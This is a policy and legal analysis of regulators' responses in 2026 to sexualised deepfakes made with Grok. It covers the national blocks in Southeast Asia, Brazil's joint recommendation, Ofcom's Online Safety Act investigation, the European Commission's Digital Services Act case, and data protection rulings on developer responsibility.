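On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to deny access to Grok, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) reports that the communication ministry relied on a 2020 regulation requiring online service providers to ensure that their systems do not contain, facilitate or spread prohibited material. Because the regulation covers facilitation, the ministry can act against a developer without deciding whether xAI or the user made the image.

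Malaysia followed on 11 January. According to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026), the MCMC called its block a "preventive and proportionate measure" and said it would last until the company had effective safeguards. The commission also appointed solicitors to begin legal proceedings, without explaining what these would involve.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing, including for paying subscribers. Unlike the earlier paywall, this changed what the public account would produce. X also promised to "geoblock" the creation of images of people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, for users of both Grok and X, in places where such images are illegal. The geoblock left the company to decide what each country's law prohibited. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's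 xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, reported the announcement as a response to a global backlash.

On 15 January, Philippine officials said they would block Grok anyway, and Renato Paraiso, the acting head of the country's cybercrime centre, told AFP that "we cannot make decisions based on announcements", according to Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes*. The next day, the Department of Information and Communications Technology asked the telecommunications regulator to cut off access within 24 hours. Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026) reported that the department invoked the Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012. Officials also cited a 2009 law against child pornography, according to Newswav's *Grok ban stays, barring safeguard measures*.

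| Country | Law cited | Blocked | Restored | Basis for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, Article 9 | 10 January | 1 February | X's written commitment, under continuing supervision |
| Malaysia | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998, section 233 | 11 January | 23 January | X's confirmation that it had put extra security measures in place |
| Philippines | Cybercrime Prevention Act 2012 and Anti-Child Pornography Act 2009 | 16 January | 21 January | A technical assessment by several agencies, and xAI's promise to change Grok |

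All three governments relied on general internet or criminal laws that predate Grok. Blocking a service also takes less proof than fining a company, because officials can order internet providers to cut off the service and argue about breaches later, whereas Ofcom must establish a breach before it can issue a fine. RSIS (2026), a research institute in Singapore, described the three countries as moving from slow adopters to "early movers in AI oversight". That seems right about speed, but blocking is a blunt power because it cuts off every lawful user and doesn't remove pictures already on X.

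Blocking can also miss its target. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* reported that the Philippine block covered Grok's own website and platform, but that people could still reach Grok inside X. The public account that had caused the outcry was therefore still available. But X had just restricted that account, and restrictions were weakest on the separate app and website. It is not clear that officials planned the block this way.

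The terms for lifting the blocks differed more than the blocks themselves. Malaysia restored access after a meeting with X on 21 January. Its communications commission relied on X's confirmation that the required measures were in place, according to the statement quoted in Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Philippine agencies did their own technical assessment before lifting the ban, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). They also obtained the broadest promise. Mitra's *CICC lifts ban on Grok AI after xAI commits to safety reforms* (2026) reports that xAI agreed to remove the image-manipulation features that made deepfakes possible and to exclude pornography altogether. If xAI kept that promise, Grok became more restricted in the Philippines than in most of the world.

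Indonesia kept Grok blocked the longest, for 22 days. X committed in writing to stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal enforcement and procedures for handling incidents, according to MLex's *Indonesia to conditionally restore Grok access after X Corp compliance pledge* (2026). A senior official, Alexander Sabar, called the commitment "the basis for evaluation, not the end of the supervision process", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). The ministry said it could suspend Grok again if it found violations, AFP reported. That threat has some credibility because the ministry had already suspended Grok once, but it depends on someone checking for violations.

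### Australia, Japan and Brazil

The other early responses left Grok running. Australia's eSafety Commissioner said on 9 January that reports about Grok had risen from almost none to several in a couple of weeks. eSafety had written to X about its safeguards and said it would use its powers, including removal notices, where material met the legal threshold. A spokesperson said that the reported images that might show children had not met the threshold for child sexual exploitation material, so eSafety issued no removal notices for them.

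The gap between several reports and millions of images is partly due to Australia's small share of X's users. It also shows how little a regulator learns by waiting for complaints, because the person in a picture may never see it or may not know that they can report it to a regulator.

Japan had an AI law, but it gave the government little enforcement power. The step available under it was to issue guidance, Bernama reported. On 16 January the Cabinet Office, which oversees the law, asked X for immediate improvements. The economic security minister, Kimi Onoda, said that X had not yet replied and that the government would examine every option, including legal measures, if nothing changed, according to Reuters' *Japan probing Musk's Grok AI service over inappropriate images* (2026).

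Brazil took longer to prepare its response, which engaged much more closely with the law. On 20 January, the Federal Public Prosecutor's Office (MPF), the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the data protection agency (ANPD) announced a joint recommendation to X's Brazilian company. They asked it to immediately stop Grok, in every version and subscription plan, from sexualising children, or identifiable adults without their permission. They also gave X 30 days to set up a way to find, review and delete such images already on the platform.

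The recommendation was not an order, but the agencies said they could take administrative or court action if X ignored it. Their legal reasoning addresses whether a platform's immunity covers images made by its own system, a question American courts have barely reached. Under Article 19 of Brazil's internet law, a platform is normally liable for other people's content only if it disobeys a court order to remove it. MPF, Senacon and ANPD thought it highly questionable that this rule protected X. In their view, X was a co-author of the images because users made them by typing requests into a tool that X had built and offered widely.

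In case a court disagreed, they also relied on a ruling by Brazil's Supreme Court, which had held Article 19 partly unconstitutional and said that platforms have a special duty of care to prevent the mass circulation of content involving certain serious crimes, including some against women and children. The consumer authorities added that X's own rules banned such images, so by tolerating them X might be misleading the customers who had accepted those rules.

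None of these theories had come before a judge in the Grok matter, so they are allegations. The most valuable part of the document is the ANPD's factual finding, based on tests, that the measures X had announced and put in place so far did not prevent the reported abuse.

### How far the orders explain the changes

X introduced the paywall before any country had blocked Grok, but after it had received notices from India and Malaysia and a letter from Ofcom. The paywall came a day after India's deadline expired. The restrictions of 14 January came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom opened its investigation. California's attorney general also opened an investigation around then, and a cease-and-desist letter followed. X's changes can't be credited to any one authority, because so many acted in the same fortnight and X was also getting a great deal of bad publicity.

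Government pressure as a whole better explains the changes. xAI had offered the "spicy" mode for about five months, and in January X at first threatened users instead of altering the product. Within about ten days, the company had altered it twice. The geoblock is the strongest evidence, because it depended on what local law prohibited, and a company worried only about its reputation would have had little reason to limit it that way.

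Bouchaud's group later measured the share of such images on X again and found that it had fallen below 10% by 13 and 14 January, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). The announcement of 14 January can hardly explain a fall that had already happened. The remaining explanations are the paywall, changes that the company had not announced, or users losing interest. AI Forensics thought the figures suggested that X had put some safeguards in place. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia probably had little direct effect on this share, since users everywhere else could still make requests.

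The improvement was also much smaller outside Grok's public account. On 22 January Conger and her colleagues reported that the account now largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, but still produced pictures of them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's app and website continued to let users generate sexual content in private. Some of that may have been consistent with X's announcement, because the geoblock applied only where the images were illegal. That defence does not cover sexual images of children, and on 19 January AI Forensics was still finding synthetic images and video from Grok's image tool that it suspected showed minors, which it passed to the French authorities.

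The blocks more plausibly led to the promises X and xAI made to the three governments concerned, since those promises answered specific demands and came while access was cut off. Later tests of Grok are better evidence than the promises of whether it then behaved as promised. Brazil's authorities asked for that kind of evidence. On 11 February they concluded that the measures X had reported were insufficient and unsupported by proof, and they imposed further obligations, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026).

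## Britain's investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, January to December 2026

Britain already had a law written for harmful online content and a regulator, Ofcom, with the staff to enforce it, so it looked better prepared to deal with Grok than the countries that blocked the chatbot under older laws. Ofcom opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, a week after first contacting the company. By early December, Ofcom had not said whether X broke the law, and it had turned out to have no power over much of what xAI's own app did.

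### What the Act required of X

The Online Safety Act's duties on illegal content took effect in March 2025, nine months before the surge in Grok images, and its duties to protect children followed in July. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026) lists the duties at issue for the company that provides X. The company had to assess the risk of people in Britain encountering illegal content on its service, take proportionate measures to prevent them from encountering "priority" illegal content, which includes CSAM and intimate image abuse, and take such content down swiftly once it knew of it. Because the Act treats pornography as harmful to children, X needed highly effective age checks to keep under-18s from seeing it.

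X also had to update its risk assessment before making any significant change to the service, according to Ofcom (2026). This may be the easiest duty to enforce in the Grok case, because Ofcom could establish a breach largely from X's own paperwork, without proving how many illegal images Grok made or who asked for them. X added its feature for editing real photographs on 29 December. If that was a significant change, the company should first have assessed how people might misuse it. Ofcom has not said what it found on this duty.

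The removal duty is harder to apply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found sexualised images of children still on X in mid-January, but it did not classify them by legal definitions, and the duty to remove an image swiftly begins when the company becomes aware of it. A company also has plenty of room to dispute what "proportionate" and "swiftly" require.

If X broke these duties, Ofcom could fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is higher. In September 2026, Ofcom fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and a further £30,000 for ignoring a binding information request (Ofcom, 2026).

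Ofcom needs a court order to have a service blocked. It can apply for one only in the most serious cases of continuing breach, and the court must consider the order appropriate and proportionate to prevent significant harm to people in Britain. Ofcom said in February that it was unlikely to seek such orders routinely because of their effect on freedom of expression. It had recently warned the provider of a suicide forum that it was ready to go to court, but only after the provider had been given a chance to respond to a provisional decision. The case for blocking X became weaker on 14 January, when the company restricted the Grok account, because a court would ask what breach was continuing. Indonesia had blocked Grok on 10 January, the day after X's first reply to Ofcom was due.

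### From the first letter to the October update

X met Ofcom's deadline of 9 January, and xAI replied the same day. Ofcom opened the case the following Monday, after what it called an expedited assessment of the evidence. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that the public and the victims "will not accept any delay", as quoted in Roch Valley Radio's *Ofcom investigating X after reports AI chatbot Grok used to create sexualised images of children*. When X announced its restrictions, Ofcom welcomed them but kept the investigation open. In *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), written that week, the law firm Simmons & Simmons expected Ofcom to ask why X had not built the restrictions into the original design.

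A week after opening the case, Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests, and more followed. On 3 February it said that such investigations typically take months. Two weeks later it announced a "behavioural audit" of X and of Grok on X, according to Digital Policy Alert. Ofcom's researchers were to carry it out in February and March using accounts and devices that Ofcom managed, which would give it some evidence that did not depend on X's answers.

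In May X made commitments to Ofcom on handling illegal hate and terrorist content, which Ofcom confirmed were separate from the Grok case (Figueiredo 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). By October X had met the agreed targets for reviewing reports more quickly, but Ofcom was still worried about how X handled such material. Ofcom has announced no comparable agreement on Grok's images.

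The next substantial news on Grok came on 14 October. Ofcom had found that users who had not proved their age could still, in some circumstances, open pornographic posts behind X's age gate. X changed its systems at once when Ofcom raised the problem. Ofcom then set aside the parts of the case about protecting children from harmful content to concentrate on illegal content. It stressed that it was making no findings on those parts and might return to them.

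This fix is the clearest change Ofcom has credited to the investigation, but it has little to do with generated image abuse. Ofcom said the flaw appeared only under specific conditions and was not directly related to the reports about Grok that led to the case. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing a news agency's investigation, reported that Grok had still generated sexualised images when users said that the people shown had not consented.

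The same article made a decision sound closer than it was, by reporting that the case had entered a new phase in which Ofcom would decide whether X had met its duties. Ofcom said in its update that it was still gathering evidence and examining whether it had reasonable grounds to believe that X had broken any of the remaining duties. It had not published a provisional notice of contravention by early December, although it had promised a further update before the end of the year.

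X's written reply and any hearing would have to come after the notice, so even a notice issued in December would be very unlikely to lead to a final decision before 2027.

Ofcom took about six months to fine Itai Tech, the nudify company, for lacking age checks. The X investigation is probably slower mostly because of what Ofcom has to prove. Anyone who visits a site can see whether it checks ages, but to judge whether a large social network took proportionate measures, Ofcom has to study its internal records and decisions. A company like X can also afford to contest every step, which gives Ofcom a reason to be thorough before it reaches a view.

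### Why the same picture can fall inside or outside the Act

Ofcom also explained in its 3 February statement why it was investigating X and not xAI. Broadly, the Act regulates services on which users share content with one another, search services, and services that publish pornography. A chatbot is outside the Act if its users can interact only with the chatbot, it does not search several websites or databases for its answers, and it cannot produce pornography. Even when the Act covers a chatbot, it may not cover everything the chatbot produces.

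Suppose that Anna's colleague, from the earlier example, uses the standalone Grok app to make a fake intimate image from her work portrait and keeps it on his phone. Making the image has been a crime at least since 6 February, when Britain's creation offence took effect. But the Act's illegal content duties apply only to "user-generated" and "search" content, and the image is neither, because no other user has received it and no search has turned it up. xAI therefore has no duty under this part of the Act to assess or reduce the risk that its app will make such images.

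If a user posts the picture on X, other users can see it and X's duties apply, whether a person, a camera or a model produced it. Ofcom therefore has power over the spread of the picture but very little over its creation. Simmons & Simmons pointed out in January that the investigation would not address the use of Grok to create the images, partly because the creation offence was neither in force yet nor one of the Act's priority offences.

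The public Grok account falls between these two cases because the chatbot itself posts the picture where others can see it. Ofcom has treated the account as part of X, and it generally regards a chatbot as a user-to-user service if users can share its output with one another. Taylor Wessing's *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, by another law firm, raised a difficulty with this: a service may be within the Act even though the output of a chatbot controlled by its provider is not regulated content. If that is right, X could argue that a picture posted by Grok's account came from the company, not a user, so the Act's duties did not apply to it.

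This argument would be awkward for X to make, because its first public response in January treated the pictures as the users' own. That position helps the company in the United States, under Section 230, but in Britain it would help Ofcom, because the Act regulates content supplied by users. No court has yet decided whether the pictures count as the users' content.

That left only the pornography rules for standalone Grok. They require services that publish pornographic material to use highly effective age checks, and in February Ofcom was considering whether to investigate xAI's compliance. It was also still demanding answers from xAI about the risks of its service. But an age-check case would have had the same limitation as the one against Itai Tech, because xAI could have complied and still let adults make such pictures.

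### Closing the gap

Members of the House of Lords had complained about this uncertainty before the Grok episode. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, a peer said some companies argued that generative AI was a search service and fully covered by the Act, while others argued the opposite. One amendment under discussion would have required AI providers to assess whether their systems could generate illegal images of child abuse.

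In February, after the scandal, Keir Starmer, then prime minister, promised to "shut a legal loophole" and make all chatbot providers follow the Act's illegal content duties, the German broadcaster DW reported. On 18 March the Lords approved harsher amendments, which would have made it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*, a note by the law firm RPC. The government preferred to extend the existing regime, under which Ofcom would supervise how companies manage the risk and prosecutors would not have to prove a crime.

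The Crime and Policing Act 2026, which became law on 29 April, lets ministers amend the Online Safety Act by regulations, a power that took effect immediately. They can use it to give providers of AI services, including chatbots, the same kinds of duty that X has, such as risk assessment, and to let Ofcom investigate and fine them. They can also cover services based abroad that have links with Britain. The Act itself puts no new illegal content duty on xAI. Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime with new duties, criminal liability* (2026) concludes that for AI services the Act "only lays the groundwork".

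The Act also requires ministers to report their progress to Parliament by 31 December 2026 unless they have laid draft regulations by then. On 8 December they opened a consultation instead. Reuters' *UK plans to extend online safety law to standalone AI chatbots* (2026) reported that the government was asking how, rather than whether, to close the gap, and that it proposed a new category of AI services under Ofcom's supervision. The consultation will close on 26 January 2027, and the government plans to lay regulations later that year, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The department acknowledged that Ofcom could not investigate standalone Grok the way it could investigate X.

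Deciding which services to include will be difficult. The power covers any internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is a small part of the service, and the consultation extends to image, video and audio generators and to tools that act on a user's behalf. Ministers can exempt some kinds of service or give them lighter duties. If they define the category narrowly, developers might again be able to avoid regulation through product design, as they can now by offering a chatbot without search or sharing features. A very broad category would make Ofcom responsible for regulating thousands of tools that carry little risk of this abuse.

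CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, argues that the word "loophole" risks understating the problem, because Parliament built the Online Safety Act around limiting the spread of content. Extending it to chatbot providers may therefore do little about images that people generate for themselves. The argument is persuasive if ministers simply apply the Act's present duties to chatbots. A duty to keep users from encountering illegal images makes little sense when the only person who sees the image is the one who asked for it, and that person is unlikely to report it.

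But the new power is wider, because it lets ministers impose duties on the "design, operation or use" of AI services in relation to illegal AI-generated content, and on the use of those services to commit priority offences. Osborne Clarke notes that creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or asking for one, will become a priority offence. Ministers could therefore require xAI to reduce the risk that Grok makes Anna's picture in the first place, and the department says providers will have to assess the risk that their service "produces" illegal content. CREATe's objection will remain fair until the government publishes regulations that impose such a duty.

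### Ofcom's measures on intimate images

On 18 May, while the X case continued, Ofcom said in *Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images* (2026) that it was tightening its codes for certain sites and apps by adding hash matching. Hash matching turns an image into a digital fingerprint, which a platform can compare with the fingerprints of images already known to be abusive. Ofcom had fast-tracked the decision because it considered the need urgent for women and girls.

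On 9 September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had until 30 September to put the technology in place or prove that they could limit the spread of these images equally well by other means. It opened an enforcement programme to check on them, and is working with SWGfL, the charity behind the Revenge Porn Helpline and StopNCII.org. A woman who has a copy of an intimate image, real or fake, can use StopNCII.org to create a fingerprint of it on her own device, which helps platforms block the image without her sending it to anyone.

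This should help most with images that people share repeatedly. It would have done much less about Grok in January, because a newly generated image has no fingerprint in any database. Anna could not have made a fingerprint for a fake she didn't know existed, but once she had found it, the fingerprint could stop her colleague and others from posting it again on platforms that use the database.

The Crime and Policing Act adds a duty for platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a report, the same limit as in the American TAKE IT DOWN Act. Failing to comply with such a requirement is a criminal offence if Ofcom has included it in a final decision. The Act also allows ministers to set up a register of intimate images that platforms would have to keep off their services, and to appoint "trusted flaggers" to report images. Ofcom said it would consult by the end of 2026 on changing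 its codes to reflect the 48-hour rule. In November it proposed tougher rules on CSAM, including AI-generated material, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026).

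## The European Commission's case on Grok under the Digital Services Act, January to December 2026

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, opened its investigation of Grok on 26 January 2026, two weeks after Ofcom opened Britain's. Like Ofcom, it could act against X as a platform but had no general power over xAI as a developer. But the EU's Digital Services Act also covers a large platform's "related systems", so the Commission may be able to demand changes to the chatbot and its image model. By early December it had not published even a provisional view that X had broken the law.

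### What the Act requires and who enforces it

The Act's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). The Commission designated X as a very large online platform in April 2023, and X now reports about 115 million monthly users there.

Under Article 34, X must assess each year the systemic risks arising from the design, functioning or use of its service and related systems. These risks include the spread of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors. X must also do a separate assessment before it launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on these risks. Article 35 requires X to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them, which can include testing and adapting its algorithms. An independent auditor checks compliance at least once a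 year, and X must publish both the risk report and the audit, according to the European Ombudsman.

To enforce these duties, the Commission can request information, hold interviews and carry out inspections. During a case, it can impose interim measures or accept binding commitments from the company to fix the problem. Otherwise it issues preliminary findings, the equivalent of Ofcom's provisional decision. The company can then read the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission consults a board of national regulators. If it confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The company may also face periodic penalties if it ignores the decision, according to The Tech Outlook's *EU Commission issues a fine of €120 million to X*.

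X's European company is in Dublin, so Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, has a supporting role in the case. It is Ireland's "Digital Services Coordinator", the national authority that handles complaints under the Act. It helped the Commission prepare the Grok investigation and is formally associated with the case, RTÉ reported. By opening the case, the Commission took away national regulators' power to enforce the Act against the same suspected breaches, according to the Commission statement that IT-Online reprinted. Coimisiún na Meán therefore can't start its own case under the Act over those breaches if the Commission's stalls.

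### From the retention order to December

In September 2025, before the surge in sexualised images, the Commission sent X an information request about Grok after the chatbot produced antisemitic posts, according to PPC Land's *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*. X therefore had reason to know that the Commission considered Grok relevant to the company's duties.

On 8 January 2026 the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of the year. The order extended an earlier one about X's algorithms and illegal content, according to GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*. It did not require X to change anything, and at that point the Commission had not opened an investigation. The order will expire before any decision is likely unless the Commission extends it again.

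The Commission's investigation covers the risks of putting Grok's functions into X, including the spread of manipulated sexual images and possible CSAM. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that these risks "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X made a risk assessment before deploying Grok's functions and sent it to the Commission. The second question could be easy to answer, because it depends on whether X has such a document from before the launch. heise online's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* reported as fact that X had made no assessment, but the Commission has made no such finding.

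According to heise online, officials saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly tried to adjust its filters. The Commission said it might impose interim measures if X made no "meaningful adjustments". X had restricted the Grok account 12 days before the case opened, which weakened the argument for an urgent order as well as Ofcom's argument for blocking.

In an earlier case, the threat of interim measures worked quickly. On 22 April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over a rewards programme in the TikTok Lite app and said it intended to impose interim measures. Two days later it welcomed TikTok's suspension of the programme, and by August it had accepted binding commitments. The case concerned the same duty to assess a feature before launch, but TikTok's feature was new and still running, and the company could switch it off without much harm to the rest of its business.

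The European Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on 6 November, has no entry on Grok after the opening of the case. The Commission has not announced preliminary findings, interim measures, binding commitments, a fine or periodic penalties over Grok. It may have sent information requests or interviewed staff without announcing it, since the list also omits the September request and the January retention order.

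### The first case against X

The Commission opened its first case against X on 18 December 2023. Two years later it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the Act. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes how X breached its transparency duties. Its paid blue checkmarks misled users, its advertising archive was unreliable, and it obstructed researchers' access to public data.

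That decision did not cover how X manages systemic risks, the part of the case closest to Grok. The Commission is still investigating that part after almost three years, and in January extended it to cover X's switch to a Grok-based system for recommending posts. The table compares the Commission's progress in these and similar cases.

| Case | Opened | Preliminary findings | Position in early December 2026 |
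|---|---|---|---|
| X, transparency | 18 December 2023 | 12 July 2024 | Fined €120 million on 5 December 2025 |
| X, risk management | 18 December 2023 | None | Open |
| AliExpress | 14 March 2024 | 18 June 2025 | Fined €550 million on 20 July 2026 |
| TikTok Lite | 22 April 2024 | None | Binding commitments accepted on 5 August 2024 |
| Meta, scam advertisements | 30 April 2024 | 3 December 2026 | Open |
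| Temu | 31 October 2024 | 28 July 2025 | Fined €200 million on 28 May 2026 |
| X, Grok | 26 January 2026 | None | Open |

By these standards the Grok case isn't yet unusually slow. The Commission took nine months to reach preliminary findings against the online marketplace Temu and more than two and a half years in the Meta case. It fined Temu ten months after the preliminary findings, the shortest such gap of the three. Even at that speed, preliminary findings on Grok in January 2027 would not lead to a fine until about November.

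Temu's case is also the most useful precedent. The Commission found that Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce without examining the risks of its own service, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). A company can therefore break the Act by assessing its risks badly, so the Commission would not have to establish how many of Grok's pictures were illegal.

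Under an action plan prompted by the fine, X will give eligible researchers free access to public data and stop forbidding them to collect it automatically, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). That should make it easier for outsiders to measure an episode like the one in January. The board of national regulators thought the plan insufficient, but the Commission accepted it after clarifying several points. X has six months from July to carry it out.

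X and Musk have asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and the US government has applied to support them. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects to how the Commission decided who is the "provider" of X. The Commission had based the fine on the turnover of either X Holdings or the "single economic unit" that Musk controls. The ruling could affect the Grok case, because the 6% ceiling on fines depends on whose turnover counts. If the court treats Musk's companies separately, X could also more easily argue that it isn't responsible for what xAI built.

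### Is Grok part of X?

Yaşar (2026) argues in *Digital Services Act as AI governance* that Grok may well be a "related system" of X. The Act does not define the term, but its explanatory text says platforms should consider all algorithmic systems that may contribute to a risk. Similar text in the EU's AI Act indicates that the Digital Services Act's risk rules apply to AI models embedded in large platforms. Users can chat privately with Grok through a tab on X and post its pictures directly to X, and xAI bought X in March 2025.

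If Yaşar is right, X's duty to reduce risks extends to the chatbot and the model behind it. The Commission could then require safeguards that stop Grok from making abusive pictures, whereas Ofcom's powers mostly concern their spread. The public account might instead count as part of X itself, but this would make little difference, since Article 34 covers both the service and its related systems.

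Yaşar acknowledges weaknesses in the argument. The lawmakers who wrote the Act had in mind companies that carry other people's content, and a platform's own output fits awkwardly into it. It is also unclear how the Act's risk rules will work with those of the AI Act. Still, X would have less room under the Digital Services Act than in Britain to argue that a picture posted by Grok is not user content, because Article 34 expressly covers risks from a service's own design.

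The Commission limited its case to Grok's functions within X, and Bouchaud writes that the Act does not cover Grok's separate website and app. The company can therefore restrict Grok on X, where the Commission is watching, and leave the same capabilities available elsewhere, which Bouchaud calls "regulatory arbitrage". In January, Grok was more restricted on its public X account than in its app. As in Britain, X's duties apply to a picture made in the app only once somebody posts it on X.

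A chatbot can come under the Digital Services Act's strictest duties on its own if enough people use it. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which had about 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. Grok has far fewer users. One estimate put the number at 83.5 million a month in late 2025. If that figure is worldwide, more than half of those users would have to be in the EU for Grok to reach the threshold.

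### What X's risk reports left out

Suzanne Vergnolle reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026) that none of X's three annual reports on its own risks mentioned or assessed Grok as a potential risk. She concludes that Grok's legal and technical links to X make it either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it. Otherwise, she argues, platforms could decide for themselves which services to assess.

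Her conclusion is convincing for the latest report but less so for all three. X submitted its first report in 2023, before Grok became part of the platform in 2024. The third, dated August 2025, covers the year to 30 June 2025, when Grok was well established on X. That year ended before xAI released its "spicy" mode and six months before X added the photo-editing feature. The duty to assess a feature before launch is therefore probably a stronger basis for a case about the surge than the annual reports.

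X has not published a detailed answer to the scoping question. In its third report, X (2025) wrote that the assessment covered its "designated service", but also quoted the Act's phrase about related systems. It said that all products go through safety checks before launch and that it has a process for identifying features likely to have a critical impact. X can dispute what counts as critical because neither the Act nor the auditors have set a threshold.

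Vergnolle also criticises the report's treatment of CSAM, whose spread X classed as a "low risk item". The rating is low partly because X scores the risk that remains after its controls. But X designed many of those controls for pictures that people upload. Hash matching for known CSAM, one of the measures Bouchaud lists, cannot detect a picture Grok has just made. X might therefore have given a different score if its assessment had included Grok.

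According to Albert (2025), *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, X's first auditor, FTI Consulting, was the only one among the auditors of 19 large services to conclude that its client had failed some of the risk duties. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations, saying that the Commission might reach different conclusions, and then hired another firm, BDO. BDO gave no opinion on Articles 34 and 35 because the Commission was already investigating X's compliance with them. In its response to that audit, X (2025) said it had controls and processes in place for every provision under investigation. If future auditors follow BDO's practice, the Commission's Grok case will discourage them from judging how X manages Grok.

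### Enforcement or new rules

Vergnolle argues more broadly that Europe may need vigorous enforcement of its existing rules more than it needs new ones, such as the EU's ban on nudification tools, which took effect the week she wrote. She asks what the Commission will do about disinformation or addictive design if it cannot get results where the images are most clearly illegal.

The first part of her case is strong as it applies to X. X already had duties to assess and reduce risks when users flooded it with Grok's pictures, and a new law would have added little if officials had enforced it at the same speed. Her comparison with disinformation is weaker. CSAM is clearly illegal, but the Commission's case depends on whether Grok falls within X's duties and how thorough a risk assessment must be, and those questions are difficult whatever the pictures show.

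Enforcement, which she prefers, would also do less against other developers. The Act does not require a nudify service with no large platform attached, such as Clothoff, to assess systemic risks, and the same is true of standalone Grok at its present size. A ban on the tool can apply to such companies regardless of how many users they have.

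## Data protection investigations of Grok and their powers over models, from January 2026

Data protection law also applies to companies of any size, and it covers a chatbot whether or not its images appear on a social network. Privacy regulators could therefore investigate xAI as well as X, and examine how xAI had built Grok. Canada's regulator ruled against both companies in June 2026, but the British and Irish regulators had announced no decision by early December.

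### Why a fake picture is personal data

In the earlier example, the fake that Anna's colleague made from her work portrait counts as her personal data because people can recognise her, even though it misrepresents her body. Canada's federal privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), similarly protects information about any identifiable individual. Philippe Dufresne, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, applied it to Grok in *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) and found that a deepfake that appears to be about a particular person is that person's information even if what it depicts is invented.

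Garante Privacy's *Avvertimento nei confronti degli utilizzatori dei servizi di generazione di contenuti multimediali* (2026), the Italian authority's warning about deepfake services, also treats faces and voices as personal data. It is more cautious about biometric data, which companies may process only under stricter conditions. A face counts as biometric data only if a system analyses it to identify someone uniquely, which a program that makes fake nudes may never do. A regulator could instead treat the picture as sensitive because it appears to concern the person's sex life, and Dufresne reasoned along those lines.

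### Why the developer is responsible

The GDPR and its British counterpart put most duties on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to process the data. X and xAI in effect told Dufresne that the user makes those decisions, since the user supplies the request. They added that people use the tool for personal and artistic purposes, and that PIPEDA therefore did not require them to obtain anyone's consent.

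Dufresne disagreed and held both companies accountable for what Grok generated. They had built the tool, hosted it and offered it to the public as a business, and had disclosed in their privacy policies that they collected what users typed and posted. Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, reads the finding as a warning that developers may have to answer for foreseeable misuse.

The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity. This might protect someone who generates a picture while it stays on his phone, but it does not protect a company that supplies the means of making it.

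The law also covers every stage at which a company handles someone's data. xAI would need a legal basis for training Grok on Anna's posts, for taking in her portrait and for producing the fake. This breadth is the main difference from online safety law. Ofcom could not investigate how the standalone Grok app made illegal images, but it noted on 3 February 2026 that the data protection regulator would examine both Grok's development and its deployment.

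In the Canadian case, xAI told Dufresne that the public Grok account, which it runs, is in many ways like any other user's account on X. That could make it harder for X to argue to Ofcom in Britain that pictures the account posts are not user content.

### The duties at issue

xAI could not rely on Anna's consent as its lawful basis, because she never gave it, and she has no contract with the company that would require it to alter her portrait. That leaves "legitimate interests", which requires the company to weigh its own or a third party's interests against hers, and to take particular care if she is a child. Ordinary photo editing might pass that test, but a sexual fake almost certainly would not. Dufresne drew a similar line under Canadian law. He accepted that the companies had a genuine business interest in an image tool, but not in one that allowed sexual deepfakes of identifiable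 people without their consent.

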